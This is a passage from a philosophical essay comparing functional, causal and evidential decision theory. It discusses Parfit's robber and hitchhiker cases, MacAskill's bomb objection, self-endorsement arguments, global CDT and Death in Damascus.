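Another of Parfit's examples is less of a problem for FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats are pointless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber knows what the drug does, so burning them achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view the burning is still rational, because it comes from a useful disposition. An FDT agent would have no reason to burn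 anything, since the robber's behaviour doesn't depend on whether she does. FDT supports an act with harmful effects only when something better depends on the same decision procedure, such as a predictor's forecast, a twin's choice or, in Procreation, a father's decision to have a child.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer an argument for moving from rational dispositions to rational acts. They write that if it is rational to commit yourself to something in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Commitments take foresight and can be expensive, and an FDT agent gets their benefits without having to make them.

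The point about expense is right, and it is a reason to want to be an FDT agent. But anyone who agrees with Parfit that acting on a useful disposition can be irrational will reject the first step of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason for judging acts by whether they fit the best disposition.

### Whether a theory should endorse itself

Yudkowsky and Soares look for that reason in self-endorsement. They expect followers of the correct theory to keep following it when they could switch. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would change herself to stop following CDT in future problems, though she would still follow it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

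MacAskill claims that every theory wins by its own measure. Demski replies that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, their own measures would often lead them to choose FDT, and FDT agents would choose it too. So the three theories aren't in the same position, even if each defines expected utility differently.

In the bomb case, the result depends on when the agent gets to choose. Suppose she can fix in advance how she will respond to a bomb, and the predictor takes account of that decision in the forecast. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, agents would fix these responses:

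| When she fixes her response | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Left | Left | Left |
| After the forecast, before looking | Right | Left | Left |
| After seeing the bomb | Right | Right | Left |

Before the forecast, a CDT agent can cause the predictor to leave the box empty by fixing on Left. After the forecast, she can't change what is in the box, so fixing on Left could only hurt her. An EDT agent would still fix on Left then, because doing so is excellent evidence that the box is empty, but that evidence is worthless once she sees the bomb.

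A CDT agent would therefore never adopt FDT in full. She would adopt a procedure that takes Left if the prediction is made after she adopts it and Right if the prediction was made before. In MacAskill's story the predictor is long dead, so a CDT agent who first hears of FDT when she is already facing the boxes has no reason to adopt any part of it.

Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to a similar argument by Gauthier. Gauthier argued that the standard theory of self-interest implies that we should believe his theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. Kagan pointed out that the two theories are incompatible. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. In the same way, we can't show that FDT is correct by pointing out that CDT agents would sometimes adopt it.

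Demski needs only the weaker claim that a correct theory shouldn't lead its followers to abandon it. That would count against CDT without relying on CDT's advice. But not every causal decision theorist accepts the requirement. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess thinks this kind of inconsistency over time is rational, and so does Joyce, based on a conversation in 2015. Parfit's robber case gives their view some support, because taking the drug was sensible even though it meant not following any sensible theory for a while. An FDT agent would take the drug too if nothing else would convince the robber. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT endorses itself in fair problems.

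Passing the test is also not much of an achievement. An agent who follows alphabetical decision theory and must choose between "keep" and "switch" will keep her theory because *k* comes before *s*.

### What to wish for a daughter

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that these other arguments get their force from utility. For example, they write that whatever theory we hold, we can agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents ought to hide from their children.

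A causal decision theorist will notice the word "news", because she already thinks one-boxing is good news but a bad choice. But we can put the question in causal terms by asking what the parent should teach. If the daughter will one day face the bomb predictor and the predictor hasn't made its forecast yet, even a CDT parent has reason to teach her FDT, because this would cause the predictor to leave Left empty. If the parent knows the predictor has already put a bomb in Left, she will hope her daughter follows CDT or EDT.

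MacAskill answers in a similar way. In a world with long-dead predictors, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the opaque boxes. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. He adds that in a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. The fairness restriction excludes this last case, but it doesn't exclude Newcomb's problem, which is equally fair whether or not a parent has looked inside the boxes, even though looking changes what the parent should hope for.

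He then proposes global CDT, which uses causal expected utility to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else, each separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what she is like. The parent can therefore want her daughter to be disposed to take Left without believing that taking Left would be rational. She doesn't need to hide the CDT textbook either, since a good one would include the advice to acquire useful dispositions before anyone makes a prediction about her daughter.

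This explains the parent's wish without FDT, but it doesn't make the daughter as successful as an FDT agent. Suppose a predictor forecasts the daughter's choice before the daughter is old enough to read. By the time she opens the textbook, acquiring the disposition can't affect the forecast, so she has no causal reason to acquire it. If she had followed FDT's reasoning from the start, the predictor could have foreseen that. Global CDT lets us say that following FDT's reasoning from the start would have been better for her, and also that taking Left now would be irrational.

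In July 2026, Schmied proposed much the same division, calling FDT a theory of commitment and leaving rationality to decision theory. Schmied thinks global CDT loses the attractive part of FDT, its single rule that you should act as you would have committed yourself to act. A general commitment to this rule would also cover situations that nobody foresaw when forming their dispositions.

Schmied says it is a tautology that we should commit ourselves to whatever it would have been good to commit to. It isn't a tautology for a CDT agent, because she gains nothing by extending her commitment to predictors who have already finished predicting. Schmied doesn't ultimately favour this framing, and thinks a full justification for taking Left would have to address metaphysical questions, such as whether we can change the past.

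### Whether MacAskill begs the question in return

Defenders of FDT can also complain that Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle for agents who are certain of each act's outcome, begs the question. If this principle simply restates CDT, he can't use it to refute a rival theory.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't restate CDT. EDT agents satisfy it at the lit bomb, because they take what they have seen as given, yet they take one box in Newcomb's problem. The principle forbids an agent to let possibilities she knows to be unreal outweigh the outcomes in front of her. FDT agents do that at the bomb, so defenders of FDT have no more reason to grant Guaranteed Payoffs than causal decision theorists have to grant premise 2.

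MacAskill's example doesn't depend on the principle, though. Most people would judge that walking into a fire to save $100 is a mistake without appealing to any principle. Defenders of FDT can reject this judgement, but offering it doesn't beg the question, even if it may not persuade them. In discussing his own verdict on blackmail, Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

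The agreement between CDT and EDT about the bomb may not be significant, even though they disagree about so much else, because each of the three theories disagrees with the other two in some case. CDT and FDT agents both smoke in the lesion problem, against EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where EDT and FDT agree against CDT.

In that case, Death has perfectly predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. She values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of living. A CDT agent declines. She knows that Death will be wherever she chooses to go, but she treats Death's location as independent of her choice when she weighs each city. She therefore calculates that at least one city already gives her a 50% chance or better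 of surviving, so the coin isn't worth $1.

If the majority judgment about the bomb case counts against FDT, the majority judgment about the coin case should count against CDT. Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT goes wrong in cases like the coin case, and says that most causal decision theorists wouldn't either. So they have little ground to object when defenders of FDT aren't moved by the majority judgment about the bomb.

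Parfit's hitchhiker looks like better evidence against Guaranteed Payoffs. Once she is in the city, she knows that paying the driver will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing, but many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this intuition is partly moral, since she would be betraying someone who saved her life.

If so, it needn't count against the principle. Schwarz points out that we can make a CDT agent cooperate by changing what she cares about. Suppose the hitchhiker minds cheating the driver as much as she would mind losing $5,000. Paying costs her $1,000, and not paying would be as bad for her as losing $5,000, so she pays, and she satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs by doing so. The agent at the bomb has nobody to cheat. Left would be the better act in the same way only if she minded breaking with her own policy more than burning to death.
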